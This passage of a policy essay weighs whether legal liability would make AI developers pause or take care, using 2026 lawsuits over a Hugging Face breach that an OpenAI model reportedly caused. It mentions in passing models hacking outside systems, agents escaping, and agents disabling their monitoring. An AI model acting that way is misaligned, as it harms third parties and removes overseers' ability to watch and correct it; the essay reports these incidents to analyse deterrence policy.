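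Neither study measured whether products became safer. A fall in patents could mean fewer dangerous products, fewer useful ones or both, and more research spending does not prove that any injuries were prevented. The companies also sold products that victims could usually trace, and they were not competing for a single enormous prize. The studies show that liability can change what companies develop, but not whether it would persuade an AI developer to give up a three-month lead.

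### Small precautions and large ones

The best argument for liability is that it applies to decisions no regulator has thought of. An engineer may notice a weakness that no safety standard covers, and a company that expects to pay for the consequences has a reason to listen. One of Ball's readers adds in a comment that a developer can invest in making its model safer much more easily than an injured bystander can.

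Liability is also more likely to persuade developers to pause briefly than to pause for long. If a three-month delay costs $5 billion, a three-day halt costs about $170 million. For a developer with $50 billion to lose, the halt is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an escape that causes $500 billion in damage by more than about a third of a percentage point. A reduction that large is plausible just after an alarm, when the chance of an escape is unusually high. The threat of damages could therefore have given OpenAI a reason to stop its hacking test on June 27, even if it would never have persuaded the company to postpone a major model.

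The best argument against relying on liability is that it fails to influence the decisions that matter most. Delaying a powerful model for months is expensive when rivals are racing, and the harm that would justify the delay is more than the developer could pay for. Raising damages beyond the developer's assets adds no deterrence. A lawsuit also comes after the harm, when a rival may already have a decisive lead in the market.

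Both arguments can be right, because they concern different decisions. Liability should improve routine care at companies that have money and expect victims to trace the models back to them. It is unlikely to slow a race by itself. Slowing a race would probably take a rule that binds every major developer.

### Conduct since the lawsuits

It is hard to tell from the lawsuits of autumn 2026 whether liability deters developers who are racing. The Hugging Face breach also brought OpenAI a great deal of bad publicity, and most of the company's visible response came before anyone sued over the breach.

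OpenAI admitted on July 21 that one of its models caused the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The nonprofit LASST filed the first suit ten weeks later. By July 24, OpenAI had promised a review with outside advisers and a public technical report, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI published the report in August.

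Hugging Face also chose public pressure over a lawsuit. Its chief executive asked OpenAI to release the agents' records and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Reputation, pressure from other AI companies and the need to help a victim are enough to explain what OpenAI did, though it may also have been responding to a lawsuit it expected.

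The White House accord is no better as evidence. Six companies signed it the same day LASST sued, so the suit cannot have caused it.

Some people expect the suits to make developers less open. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) predicts that company lawyers will push executives to tone down their safety warnings, because every warning helps a claimant show that the company foresaw the danger. It also says that a record of warnings and precautions could help a company defend itself. OpenAI's conduct so far does not fit the prediction, because its October disclosure about agents disabling monitoring came after LASST had sued. OpenAI may become less open now that California has used the disclosure against it.

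The suits may affect development through court orders instead of damages. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes an injunction will lead OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models. The day before LASST sued, Florida's attorney general asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. Such an order would work even if OpenAI could not pay for a catastrophe. But if the order bound only OpenAI, rivals could keep racing, and Gan's model suggests that most of the danger would remain.

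None of the three suits over escaped agents seeks damages for victims. They can show how developers respond to publicity and possible court orders, but they provide almost no evidence on whether the prospect of paying victims would make a developer slow down.
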